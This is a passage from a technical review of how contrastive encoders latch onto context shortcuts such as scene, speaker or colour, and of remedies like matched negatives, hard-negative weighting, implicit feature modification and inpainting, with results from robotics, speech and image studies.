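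The encoder probably learned the objects because they were easier to learn than the tasks. Saturation does not explain this, because learning the tasks could still have lowered the loss considerably. If all tasks are equally common, knowing the object set provides only 0.74 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits for knowing the task. The clusters show only what dominates the distances, so the encoder may have represented the tasks too, but more weakly.

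Jang and colleagues then trained the video encoder to predict the embedding of the written command. A scene may contain up to 15 objects, but a command such as "place grapes in red bowl" mentions only the ones that matter. The similarities between video embeddings followed the tasks more closely after this change, but the robot still had trouble with videos of new tasks. The table gives the robot's average success rate in per cent, with four or five irrelevant objects in the scene.

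| New tasks | Written command | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks with objects from one set | 48 | 19 |
| 24 tasks that mix the two sets | 29 | 2 |

Mixing the sets hurt in both cases, but much more with videos. The video embeddings may still have depended heavily on the object set, which would explain the difference, but a video of an unfamiliar combination of objects may also be harder to interpret for other reasons.

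In the same project, starting scenes could also have become a shortcut. When the operators recording demonstrations chose their own tasks, they tended to pick whatever was easy with the objects as they lay. The starting scene then predicted the task, so a robot could learn to act on the scene and ignore the command. To prevent this, the researchers assigned tasks at random and added random noise to the command's embedding during training. They call the noise critical for getting the robot to follow the command rather than coincidences in the camera image. They don't report success rates without these two measures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

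### Matching instructions to a change

Written instructions take a lot of work to collect, but any recording can serve as a demonstration of how to reach its own last image. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) presented GRIF, a method that combines both kinds of data. About 7,000 recordings with written instructions and 47,000 without were recorded with a robot arm in 24 toy kitchens and similar settings.

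Matching each instruction to an image of the finished task, as CLIP matches captions to pictures, can confuse different tasks because an instruction usually describes a change. Suppose the last image shows a knife on a cloth and a pan at the front of the table. The instruction may have been to put the knife on the cloth when the pan was already at the front, or to move the pan to the front when the knife was already on the cloth. An encoder that is given only the last image has to give both tasks the same embedding.

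GRIF therefore uses one encoder, f, for the instruction ℓ and another, h, for the first image s₀ and the goal image g together. The similarity between an instruction and a pair of images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, f(ℓ) and h(s₀, g). InfoNCE trains the encoders on the 7,000 labelled trajectories to find the right pair of images for each instruction and the right instruction for each pair. The researchers then freeze both encoders and train the robot to imitate the actions in all the trajectories. When a trajectory has no instruction, the robot learns from the embedding of its images. Since the embeddings of an instruction and its matching images should be similar, the robot can later follow an instruction without a goal image.

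They tested the robot on 15 instructions that were not in the training data, with five or ten attempts at each. The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from the results for each instruction.

| Method | Scene A (8 instructions) | Scene B (3) | Scene C (4) | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIF | 74 | 87 | 90 | 81 |
| BC-Z, adapted to goal images | 34 | 33 | 75 | 45 |
| LLfP | 19 | 27 | 55 | 30 |
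| R3M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LCBC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LCBC learns only from the labelled trajectories. LLfP trains one policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) on instructions and goal images but has no loss that aligns their embeddings. R3M uses a frozen image encoder that other researchers had trained for robotics. The adapted version of BC-Z pulls matching embeddings together but does not push mismatched ones apart. When these methods failed, the robot often reached for the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place.

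Myers and colleagues also removed parts of GRIF one at a time and tested the results on the eight instructions in scene A.

| Version | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 74 |
| Encoders and robot policy trained together | 71 |
| Labelled trajectories only | 48 |
| Goal image without first image | 41 |
| No contrastive loss | 41 |
| No pretrained CLIP | 8 |

According to the paper's text, the version without the first image failed almost completely, but in the results for individual instructions that version scores 41 per cent and the version without CLIP fails almost completely. Either the text or the labels on the results must be wrong. Whichever is wrong, the full method is clearly better than both versions.

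### Can GRIF still match by scene?

An encoder that is shown the first image can still use the scene as a shortcut. Both images show the same objects, and the instruction names some of them. As with ordinary captions, the encoder may be able to match the instruction to the images from those objects alone, without working out what moved.

The architecture does not force the encoder to represent a change either. To make CLIP accept two images at once, Myers and colleagues copied the weights W of its first layer and halved them. The output of that layer is initially:

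½(Ws₀ + Wg)

This is an average of the two images, so the background is fully preserved. Swapping the first image and the goal image initially makes no difference, so the network cannot yet distinguish moving a pan forward from moving it back. Weights of W and −W would have given W(g − s₀), which cancels everything that stays the same. During training, the encoder has to learn to represent the change between the images, and it will do so only if that helps with the matching.

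Myers and colleagues recognised this problem. They write in an appendix that most examples in an ordinary random batch would come from different scenes, so the encoders would learn to tell tasks apart by their objects. They therefore drew only half of each batch of 256 at random. They filled the other half with trajectories in the order the dataset stored them, which put many from the same scene together as context-matched negatives. But they did not include ordinary batches in their ablations, so we don't know how strong the shortcut would have been or how much the special batches helped.

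The robot's behaviour is some evidence that the encoders learned more than the scene. If the embeddings captured only the scene, the robot would act the same way for all eight instructions in scene A, yet it succeeded at each in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The retrieval scores are harder to interpret. Given an instruction, GRIF ranked the right pair of images in its top five out of 256 in 86 per cent of cases (52 per cent when trained with only 1,000 instructions). Matching the objects named in the instruction to those in the images could explain part of this if the 256 trajectories came from many scenes.

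The method also has a limit that no choice of negatives can remove. Myers and colleagues point out that the method does not suit instructions about how to do something, such as pouring water slowly. Keeping a cup upright is another example, because a cup that tilts on the way but ends upright leaves the same first and last images as one that never tilts.

### Following the steps or remembering the room

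A robot that ignores its instructions may still do well in rooms it was trained in. In *LACMA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with ALFRED, a simulation of household tasks in which each task comes with a goal and step-by-step instructions. When given only the goal, an existing model still succeeded 22.0 per cent of the time in rooms from the training data, compared with 34.7 per cent when it also had the instructions. In new rooms, it succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time even with the instructions.

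One method adds a contrastive loss that matches the model's internal state at each moment to the instruction for the current step. The negatives include the other steps of the same task, which are context-matched because they take place in the same home. The model also learns to predict short patterns of movement, such as a step to the left, that correspond more closely to the instructions than single movements do.

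| Model | Known rooms | Known rooms, no step instructions | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 34.7 | 22.0 | 3.5 |
| With contrastive loss only | 35.4 | | 5.0 |
| With movement patterns only | 31.5 | | 2.7 |
| LACMA (both) | 36.9 | 0.0 | 8.2 |

Yang and colleagues take the drop to zero as a sign that their model, LACMA, depends on the instructions. It clearly does, but the input still included the goal, and a model that could follow it might be expected to complete a few tasks. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar form of the input. In their other test, they changed the instructions instead of removing them, and LACMA's output changed 79.7 per cent of the time in known rooms, compared with 48.2 per cent for the existing model.

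The experiments did not test negatives from the same task separately from those from other tasks, so the contribution of same-task negatives is unclear. These negatives could also introduce a new shortcut similar to the clock on the wall. The steps always come in order, so a model could match early moments to the first instruction and late moments to the last without learning what either instruction means.

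### Contact and the robot's own pose

Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, train encoders to estimate which future states a robot can reach from its present state and action. Each positive pair combines a state and action with a later state from the same trajectory. Until the robot touches an object, the object usually lies still or moves on its own, so a pair from before contact doesn't show what pushing does. An encoder could match many such pairs by the object's position.

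Unlike the Sokoban study, which changed the negatives, Shen and colleagues' method selects more positives in which the robot and object are touching or nearly touching. In games of air hockey with a real robot, the share of shots that hit the target rose from 25 to 60 per cent. Shen and colleagues were addressing the rarity of contact in the training data and did not measure a context shortcut, so the result doesn't establish that the encoder had previously relied on resting positions.

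Scenes are a more obvious problem in vision-language-action models, which combine a pretrained image-text network with a network that generates movements. In *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) plotted the image-text network's embeddings of a robot opening microwave and cabinet doors in different simulated kitchens. The embeddings clustered by kitchen layout and large objects, not by how far the robot had got with the task.

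Their remedy is a version of InfoNCE in which every item in the batch is a positive to some degree. The weight of item j for anchor i depends on the distance between the robot's own states, qᵢ and qⱼ, which describe the position and rotation of its hand and how far the gripper is open:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖/β) / Σₖ exp(−‖qᵢ − qₖ‖/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and a batch contains three frames to compare with the anchor. An altered copy of the anchor, at distance 0, gets 73 per cent of the weight. A frame from another kitchen with almost the same pose, at distance 0.1, gets 27 per cent. A frame from the anchor's kitchen with a very different pose, at distance 1, gets almost none. Training therefore pulls together frames from the two kitchens when their poses are similar. But the copy still has the largest weight and shares the anchor's kitchen, so recognising the kitchen can still help. The method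 makes the copy by masking the features from one randomly chosen camera. This does not specifically hide irrelevant regions, and the remaining cameras still show the kitchen.

With this loss, the success rate rose from 65.7 to 69.7 per cent on 24 simulated kitchen tasks and from 45.0 to 58.3 per cent on tasks with a real robot. With only 30 demonstrations per task, the simulated robot succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time without an extra loss, about 50 per cent with a loss modelled on time-contrastive networks, and 53.0 per cent with the new one. Kim and colleagues showed that scenes dominated the original embeddings and that the robot improved, but these success rates do not measure how much of the improvement came from relying less on the scene.

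The robot's pose is a sensible target for an encoder that has to control an arm, but it would be a poor one for learning what the cup's owner cares about. The hand's rotation shows whether the cup is upright, but its position also shows which shelf the motion started from. At the start of each motion, the loss would pull together motions from the left shelf and separate them from those on the right, the shortcut that the owner's answers were supposed to rule out.

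## Can a better choice of positive and negative pairs remove the shortcut?

The cup's owner can keep the starting shelf from becoming a shortcut by having the two upright motions start from different shelves, or by having the tilted motion start from the same shelf as the anchor. More generally, a designer can choose positives that differ from the anchor in context or negatives that share its context.

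If the positive starts from the other shelf, an encoder that separates the shelves also separates the positive from the anchor, which raises the loss. Separating the shelves doesn't lower the loss if the negative starts from the anchor's shelf. A conflict triplet combines both effects.

The two choices also require different knowledge. The designer needs labels for the target concept to find a positive in another context, or a way to change the context without changing the concept, such as pasting in a new background. To find a negative in the same context, the designer needs to know the context or a proxy for it, such as which recording an item came from. Labels for the target concept aren't necessary here, but without them some negatives will show the same concept as the anchor.

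### What two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, argue that two views of an image should share everything that matters for the later task and nothing else. If x is the image, y its label and v₁ and v₂ the views, the best views minimise

I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Under the condition, each view must contain as much information about the label as the whole image does. Recolouring reduces the information the views share, and it meets the condition if the label doesn't depend on colour.

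The proof assumes an encoder that keeps exactly what the views share, but real encoders often drop shared features. Tian and colleagues found this themselves in videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. One view was a series of early frames, and the other was a later frame in which they could replace the digit, its position or the background. The table shows the error rates of linear readouts. Guessing would be wrong about 90 per cent of the time for the digit and the background, which have ten classes each.

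| Shared by both views | Digit errors (per cent) | Background errors (per cent) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 4.0 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

When the views share the digit, its position and the background, the encoder learns almost nothing about the digit. Changing the background between the views cuts digit errors from 88.8 to 14.5 per cent. This is a clear success, but the researchers knew that the background was the problem and could replace it at will. The digit can also crowd out position. An encoder whose views share the digit and its position locates the digit no better than one whose views share only the digit.

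With ordinary photographs, making the two views more different helps only up to a point. Tian and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same photograph. As they moved the patches farther apart, accuracy on two sets of small photographs rose until the offset reached 128 pixels, then fell. Accuracy on ImageNet also peaked at intermediate strengths of recolouring and cropping.

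### When an augmentation removes something useful

Recolouring images during contrastive training can remove colour information that a later task needs, such as telling red cars from yellow ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this kind of loss by adding random rotation to MoCo's augmentations. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying which of four rotations had been applied to an image fell from 61.1 to 43.3 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent. Accuracy at classifying objects into 100 categories also fell, from 81.0 to 79.4 per cent.

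They then rotated both copies of each photograph by the same random angle, so that rotation could help to identify the positive. The rotation probe reached only 45.5 per cent, perhaps because other features already identified the photograph well enough.

Their remedy, LooC, gives the encoder several outputs and makes each one ignore a different set of changes. For the rotation output, the positive is a copy with the anchor's rotation but different colours, and copies of the same photograph with other rotations serve as extra negatives. Those negatives differ from the anchor mainly in rotation, so the encoder has to represent it. Rotation accuracy rose to 65.2 per cent, and object accuracy was 80.2 per cent. On photographs of 1,010 species, a version with outputs for both colour and rotation reached 44.0 per cent, compared with 36.2 for ordinary MoCo. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts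 the idea to music by recording which augmentations each copy of a clip has received. In each augmentation's output, two copies count as positives only if neither has received that augmentation.

*Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether the purpose of augmentation is to make an encoder ignore features. Designers could make an encoder ignore colour by converting every image to grey, but they don't, because colour helps with tasks such as identifying birds. Random recolouring may be useful because it makes colour too unreliable to identify the positive by itself, while leaving some colour information in the embedding.

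### Negatives that the encoder finds difficult

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, choose negatives without any knowledge of the context. Their method favours candidates that the encoder currently places near the anchor. The weight of a candidate x⁻ is proportional to

exp(β f(x)·f(x⁻))

where f(x) is the anchor's embedding and β sets how strongly the method prefers hard negatives. Suppose two candidates have inner products of 2 and 1 with the anchor. They have equal weight at β = 0, but the nearer one gets 73 per cent at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 2. The method applies these weights to the negatives already in the batch, which takes only two extra lines of code.

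If the encoder relies on the room, the candidates nearest the anchor come from the same room, so the method finds context-matched negatives without anyone having to specify the context. But the nearest candidates are also the most likely to show the same thing as the anchor, and so to be false negatives. Robinson and colleagues therefore subtract their estimated contribution from the loss, using the positives and an assumed share of false negatives to estimate it.

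This correction could preserve a shortcut. Suppose every positive comes from the anchor's room and the encoder represents only the room, so negatives from that room have the same representation as positives. If the assumed share of false negatives equals the share of negatives from the anchor's room, then at β = 0 the correction cancels those negatives completely. Only negatives from other rooms remain, and the encoder can easily separate them from the anchor.

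Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, draw negatives from a "ring" around the positive, which excludes the easiest candidates and the nearest ones. This raised linear-probe accuracy by 2 to 5 points for three existing methods. Harder negatives can therefore improve an encoder, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that they removed a shortcut.

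The 2021 experiments by Robinson and colleagues on Trifeature, whose images have known colours, shapes and textures, are more informative. They varied β and the temperature. With a high temperature or a low β, encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Lowering the temperature or raising β improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. For an encoder that relies on colour, the hardest negatives are images that share the anchor's colour, so it cannot use colour to distinguish them from the positive.

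The trade-off isn't inevitable. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 increased shape accuracy from 66 to 81 per cent, and raising it further to 0.5 reduced shape accuracy to 44 per cent. Colour accuracy was 100 per cent at all three.

Designers can also have a model write hard negatives, but this may add a shortcut, as altered captions did. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes the problem in document search, where some negatives come from the collection and others are generated. An encoder that recognises generated text can reject it without judging its relevance. The paper defines shortcut learning as any case where a negative's similarity score carries information about its source. That definition seems too broad, since generated negatives may be closer to the query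 than those from the collection, and even a perfect encoder would then score them higher.

### Do matched negatives erase the context?

Robinson and colleagues explain the trade-off with Proposition 2, which makes the same assumptions about features as their first theorem. Suppose that in every comparison the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same values for a set of features S, though these values may change from one comparison to the next. Then any encoder that minimises InfoNCE with unlimited negatives suppresses S.

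The proof treats each value of S separately. Among items with the same value, an optimal encoder gives the anchor and the positive the same embedding and spreads the embeddings evenly over the sphere. This holds for every value, so the distribution of embeddings doesn't depend on S, and no classifier can recover S from them.

In this model, matched negatives remove the context from the embedding. With other losses, they may only remove the benefit of encoding it. In the earlier two-number embedding, the first number places the rooms 10 apart and the second shows the action. If all three clips in a triplet come from one room, the first number adds nothing to either distance, so the triplet loss is the same whether the rooms are 10 apart or 0 apart. Lowering the loss therefore doesn't require changing the first number. If the positive came from the other room, the first number would add 100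 to its squared distance from the anchor, and training would shrink the gap between the rooms.

Training with cosine similarity pushes the encoder harder to discard the context, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of embeddings. If the room takes up half of an embedding's squared length, two clips from that room cannot have a similarity below 0, whereas without the room their similarity could fall to −1. But the embeddings can still encode the room. An encoder might place kitchen clips of pouring and stirring at the top and bottom of a circle, and workshop clips of the same actions at the left and right. Within each room the two actions are as far apart as possible, yet a classifier with an extra layer could still recover the room. Proposition 2 excludes this case by assuming that the remaining features fill the whole sphere.

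Removing information about the room doesn't guarantee a useful embedding, either. Suppose the embedding is a single number that is 1 for pouring and −1 for stirring in the kitchen, and the reverse in the workshop. The number carries no information about the room and separates the actions perfectly within each room, but a search for clips similar to pouring in the kitchen would return clips of stirring in the workshop. The proof of Proposition 2 permits such encoders because it constructs the optimal encoder separately for each value of S. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves a similar result for augmented images. If augmented copies of different images never coincide, shuffling the embeddings among the images doesn't change the loss but can make the embeddings useless for classification.

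Arranging the actions the same way in both rooms would probably be easier for a real network. The problem matters less in Sokoban, because a program choosing a move compares only states of the same maze. When comparisons cross contexts, taking positives from other contexts is a more direct solution, because the encoder with reversed numbers would have a high loss on those pairs.

An experiment on speech recordings gives some idea of how much context survives in practice. In *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on 100 hours of English read aloud by 251 people. The anchor was a moment in a recording, and the positive was a later moment in the same recording. In ordinary training, the negatives came from other recordings. In the conditional version, they came from other recordings of the same speaker, or from the same recording. The table gives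 the accuracy of linear classifiers.

| Source of negatives | Phonemes (per cent) | Speaker (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Any recording | 63.6 | 93.4 |
| Same speaker | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Same recording | 64.5 | 71.6 |

A classifier that picks the right speaker out of 251 71 per cent of the time clearly has plenty of information about the speaker. Tsai and colleagues don't report a classifier's accuracy on an untrained network, so some of that information may have been available before training. The improvement on phonemes is small, perhaps because the speaker's voice never made them much harder to recognise.

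The same method helped more when the training data combined three collections of images. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SimCLR reached 53.4 per cent accuracy when trained on that collection alone and 50.4 per cent when trained on all three. Accuracy rose to 57.5 per cent when it was trained on all three but each anchor's negatives came only from the anchor's own collection. Presumably the encoder can easily tell the collections apart, so it learned little from negatives in the other two.

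A batch may contain few items that share the anchor's context, especially if the context has many values. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) identifies sampling such items as the common technical difficulty of these methods. It also describes methods that use extra information in the opposite way, treating items with the same value as similar. The designer therefore has to decide whether to use speaker labels to suppress the voice or to emphasise it.

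### Negatives from the anchor's own cluster

Zhang and colleagues replace the known attribute with clusters that the encoder itself produces. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder in the ordinary way.
2. Sort its embeddings into clusters.
3. Train another encoder, taking each anchor's negatives only from items that shared its cluster in every earlier stage.
4. Repeat, then join the embeddings from all stages end to end.

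If the first encoder sorts Trifeature images by colour, the second has to tell apart images of the same colour, so it may learn texture. Joining the embeddings keeps the colour information that the second encoder may lose. The table compares SimCLR with three stages of this method, each with five clusters. In the last dataset, each image combines a small photograph with an unrelated handwritten digit in an extra channel.

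| Feature | SimCLR (per cent) | Three stages (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 81 | 100 |
| Trifeature, colour | 100 | 100 |
| Faces, smiling or not | 75 | 79 |
| Photograph with digit, object class | 29 | 87 |
| Photograph with digit, digit | 98 | 99 |

The final embedding comes from three encoders, so it is longer than SimCLR's. Zhang and colleagues don't compare it with three ordinary SimCLR encoders joined together, but their tests of single stages suggest that the choice of negatives matters. With only two clusters per stage, the encoders did not learn the photograph up to stage 4, and then the stage 5 encoder abruptly learned it and got worse at the digit. The delay makes sense because specifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits and a division into two clusters holds at most one bit constant, so it takes several stages before the digit stops being useful.

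More clusters speed this up but leave fewer negatives in each group. If the training set has M items and the batch size is b, then N stages with K clusters each should satisfy Kᴺ ≤ M/b. Holding constant a context that carries 15 bits, as in the earlier calculation, would require more than 32,000 groups.

They also applied the method to CLIP, training it further on 12 million captioned images. The test used pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost identically despite a visible difference, such as which way a rabbit is facing. Accuracy rose from 20.0 to 32.6 per cent for the larger of two models. That is a gain of only 17 of the 135 pairs, which cover nine properties with 15 pairs each. On orientation, the number of pairs it got right fell from four to one. The comparison also lacks a CLIP model trained further on the same images with ordinary negatives.

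Clusters reflect whatever is easy for the encoder to learn, which could be the target concept. The method therefore keeps the output of every stage, but this also keeps the shortcut. A classifier can ignore the part of the embedding that encodes the room, but a search by distance uses the whole embedding unless someone works out which stage learned the room and leaves it out.

### Captions that make emotion necessary

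The encoder that became worse at recognising emotion after training on spoken words provides a test on real recordings. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* argues that a corpus teaches an attribute only if the encoder needs it to tell the positive from the negatives, and that this matters more than the amount of data. The encoder had learned emotion from the small set of actors' clips, but not from the same number of passes through about four times as many clips with captions naming emotions or vocal sounds.

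The actors' clips have only 374 distinct captions, because the actors repeat twelve sentences in different tones, while the larger corpus has 25,392. In random sets of 128 items, 55.6 per cent of the actors' clips shared their exact caption with another clip in the same set, compared with 3.8 per cent in the larger corpus.

The recordings differ too, so the study then kept the larger corpus's audio and changed only the training. In one experiment, each batch contained clips with similar scenes. In another, new captions described only the emotional tone, which left 16 distinct captions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each of the last two rows is an average over three runs, which also used stored captions from the whole corpus as negatives.

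| Captions | Batches | Emotion | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 23.1 | 92.6 |
| Original | Similar scenes | 22.2 | 93.1 |
| Original | Random | 22.1 | 93.0 |
| Emotional tone only | Random | 31.0 | 90.3 |

Grouping similar scenes didn't help. It raised the average similarity of captions in a batch only from 0.65 to 0.71, so the model could still use small differences between scenes to pick the right caption. The new captions raised emotion accuracy by 8.9 points, but by only 1.9 points on a second set of recordings, in which actors improvise.

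The study attributes the gain to caption collisions, which are negatives with the same caption as the anchor. But such a negative also has the same emotion label, so a model cannot tell the two apart by recognising the emotion. In the actors' corpus, the useful negatives are more likely those with the same sentence and a different emotion. The new captions also changed the positives by leaving out the scene, so a clip and its caption no longer shared it. A better test of the negatives would keep "a man yelling, ducks nearby" as the positive and add "a man laughing, ducks nearby" as a negative.

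The claim about volume is well supported for this encoder, which learned nothing about emotion from four times as many clips until the captions changed. But the new captions recovered only about a third of the gain from the actors' clips. The rest may come from the recordings, because the main test also uses actors who speak fixed sentences. The study acknowledges this, and that the new captions amount to emotion labels.

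### When the context matters

A context feature can be a shortcut and still contain information that the encoder needs. The walls of a Sokoban maze identify the episode, but they also determine which moves are possible. Suppose the player stands two squares from a box. If a wall lies between them, reaching the box may take twelve moves instead of one. An encoder that discarded information about the walls would assign the same distance in both cases.

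Negatives from the same maze don't necessarily have this effect. The positive might show the player five squares away along an open corridor, and the negative two squares away behind a wall. The encoder needs the walls to judge these distances and recognise which state comes sooner, even though the walls no longer help to identify the maze. Proposition 2 doesn't cover this case, because in its model the shared features don't influence which values of the other features occur together.

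Taking positives from other mazes would be riskier. If the designer paired states with the same player and box positions but different walls, training would pull together the representations of states that are very different distances from the solution.

The Sokoban experiments may also understate the harm done when an embedding leaves out the walls. The program computes each move from the puzzle's rules, so it never moves through a wall, even if the embedding ignores walls. Ziarko and colleagues hope to extend the method to tasks such as robotic assembly, where the result of an action is uncertain. If a robot had to predict that result from its embeddings, they would need to contain information about obstacles.

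Designers who aren't sure whether a context feature will matter can keep it in a separate part of the embedding, as Xiao and colleagues do with rotation. The user can then include that part only for the tasks that need it.

### Unknown and inseparable contexts

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to know which variable to hold constant. A designer can use a stand-in such as the recording, the collection or a cluster, but this controls only for what the stand-in captures. For example, drawing negatives from the same recording controls for the room but not for the time shown on a clock on its wall.

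A few labels for the target concept can partly replace knowledge of the context. Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform the colours of images and split the result into two views. It learned to make the views share as little information as possible while each still predicted the labels of 5,000 images. They then trained the encoder on 105,000 images without using the labels. When the network started from ordinary red, green and blue channels, accuracy rose from 81.5 to 86.0 per cent. When it learned the views without labels, accuracy reached 82.4 per cent and varied widely between runs, because the network often removed useful information as well. The gain was only 0.4 percentage points when the original channels already separated brightness from colour. The network could change only colours, so it could not have removed a background.

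None of these methods works if the context and the target concept always occur together. Suppose every upright motion in the owner's recordings starts from the left shelf and every tilted one from the right. An upright anchor then has no positive from the right shelf and no negative from the left. Taking negatives from the anchor's shelf would make matters worse, because they would all be upright too and would not train the encoder to represent whether the cup is upright.

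The problem is easier if the data contain a few exceptions. If 1 per cent of triplets are conflict triplets and the rest are easy, the designer can give each conflict triplet 99 times the weight of an easy one. The two kinds then have equal total weight, and in the earlier calculation separating the two contexts no longer lowers the triplet loss. However, if there are only a handful of exceptions, the encoder might memorise them.

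If every upright motion starts from the left shelf and every tilted one from the right, somebody has to add information that the recordings lack. The owner could record upright motions from the right shelf and tilted ones from the left, or engineers could simulate them. They could also cut the start from every recording, but this works only if they already suspect that the shelf is the shortcut and the rest of the path doesn't reveal which shelf the motion started from.

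## Can a different loss or an added objective remove it?

Choosing better pairs takes some knowledge of the context, and the right pairs may not exist. Other remedies keep the same pairs. Some change the loss so that an easy feature satisfies it less quickly. Others add a second task, such as reconstructing the input, that the encoder cannot do with the shortcut alone.

### Making the positive harder to pick out

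On Trifeature, harder negatives improved some features at the expense of others. Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. For each anchor, the method moves the embeddings of the positive and the negatives a small distance in the directions that most increase the InfoNCE loss. The encoder then has to identify the positive from these modified embeddings. If the encoder currently relies on colour, the change makes colour less reliable for telling the positive from the negatives.

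Finding the worst directions takes no search. Let v be the anchor's embedding, v⁺ the positive's and vᵢ⁻ those of the negatives, all of length 1, and let ε be the largest move allowed. The loss depends on v⁺ only through the inner product v·v⁺, and it rises as this product falls. Adding a vector δ to v⁺ changes the product by v·δ. Among all vectors no longer than ε, the one that lowers the product most points directly away from the anchor, so δ = −εv. Since v has length 1, the product falls by exactly ε. By the same argument, each negative moves by εv towards the anchor, and its similarity rises by ε. The new loss is:

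L_ε = −log ( exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((v·vᵢ⁻ + ε)/τ) ) )

Training minimises the average of this and the ordinary loss, which takes two extra lines of code.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−ε/τ) gives a simpler form:

L_ε = −log ( exp(v·v⁺/τ) / ( exp(v·v⁺/τ) + exp(2ε/τ) Σᵢ exp(v·vᵢ⁻/τ) ) )

Every negative counts exp(2ε/τ) times, or 7.4 times if ε and τ are both 0.1. If one negative shares the anchor's context, this raises the loss of the idealised encoder that represents only the context from 0.69 to 2.13 nats, so learning something else would reduce the loss by more. But if no negative shares the context, the negatives contribute almost nothing to the loss, and multiplying their contribution changes little. The method should therefore do little against a shortcut that gives every item its own value.

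The factor is also the same for all negatives, so it doesn't change how the push is divided among them, whereas lowering the temperature concentrates the push on the nearest negatives. This difference may be why implicit feature modification avoids the trade-off. On Trifeature, with ε at 0.1, it improved the linear readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested.

The gains on photographs were small. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4 per cent with MoCo-v2 to 81.1 with the best ε. Averaging the two losses seems to matter, because the modified loss alone did about as well as the ordinary one across four other datasets (76.0 against 75.9 per cent). Nobody had identified a shortcut in these photographs, so the gains could have come from something other than removing one.

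Robinson and colleagues also trained encoders on lung scans from COPDGene, a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With ε at 0.1, a linear readout explained 61.5 per cent of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6, and 69.1 per cent in another, up from 66.1. Accuracy at grading one form of emphysema fell from 55.7 to 55.3 per cent, and accuracy at grading breathlessness stayed at 50.4. The paper reports improvements on every outcome, but this requires choosing the best ε for each.

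### Rebuilding the input

An encoder that has to reconstruct its input cannot keep only the shortcut, and the autoencoder trained on RandBit was less affected than SimCLR. But autoencoder embeddings tend to be less conveniently arranged for classification, so it makes sense to combine reconstruction with contrastive training.

Li, Fan and colleagues combined a contrastive loss with inpainting in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2023). They hid random patches of each image, passed the rest through the encoder, and trained a second network, the decoder, to fill in the gaps. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus ten times the squared reconstruction error. Training starts with inpainting alone, and the decoder is not needed once training ends.

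Their theoretical argument starts from an encoder with few outputs that minimises InfoNCE. Adding outputs that are always zero leaves every inner product unchanged, so the loss stays the same. The gradient for the new outputs is also zero, because it is a weighted sum of the other embeddings' values for those outputs, which are all zero. The larger encoder can therefore stop learning at this point, while a high reconstruction error would make it keep learning. The proof shows only that such a point is a local minimum or a saddle point, and training usually escapes saddle points. It also doesn't prove that the small encoder had lost information, since even a few real numbers can store a lot of it.

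The experiments are more convincing. One dataset consists of handwritten digits placed on unrelated photographs, and another, FairFace, contains faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on frozen encoders. The last row is for networks trained with all the labels.

| Training | Digit | Background | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
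| SimCLR | 14.9 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 78.1 | 61.7 |
| MoCo | 15.7 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 78.6 | 61.9 |
| BYOL | 15.5 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 78.6 | 62.3 |
| MoCo with inpainting | 88.3 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 | 61.2 |
| Supervised | 93.0 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 91.9 | 68.8 |

Adding an inpainting objective restored digit accuracy almost completely, while doubling the size of SimCLR's embedding did not improve it. On faces, Li and colleagues suspect that the encoders learn ethnicity at the expense of other attributes. In support of this, embeddings from a network trained only on ethnicity labels gave 42.1 per cent accuracy on age and 76.8 on gender, nearly as high as the contrastive encoders. Most of the differences disappeared when they fine-tuned the encoders with labels instead of freezing them. SimCLR then reached 92.4 per cent on digits, compared with 93.3 with inpainting.

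They also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the similar colours of two crops from one photograph. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet as they removed augmentations.

| Training | All augmentations | No colour changes | Cropping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting alone | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| SimCLR | 67.9 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
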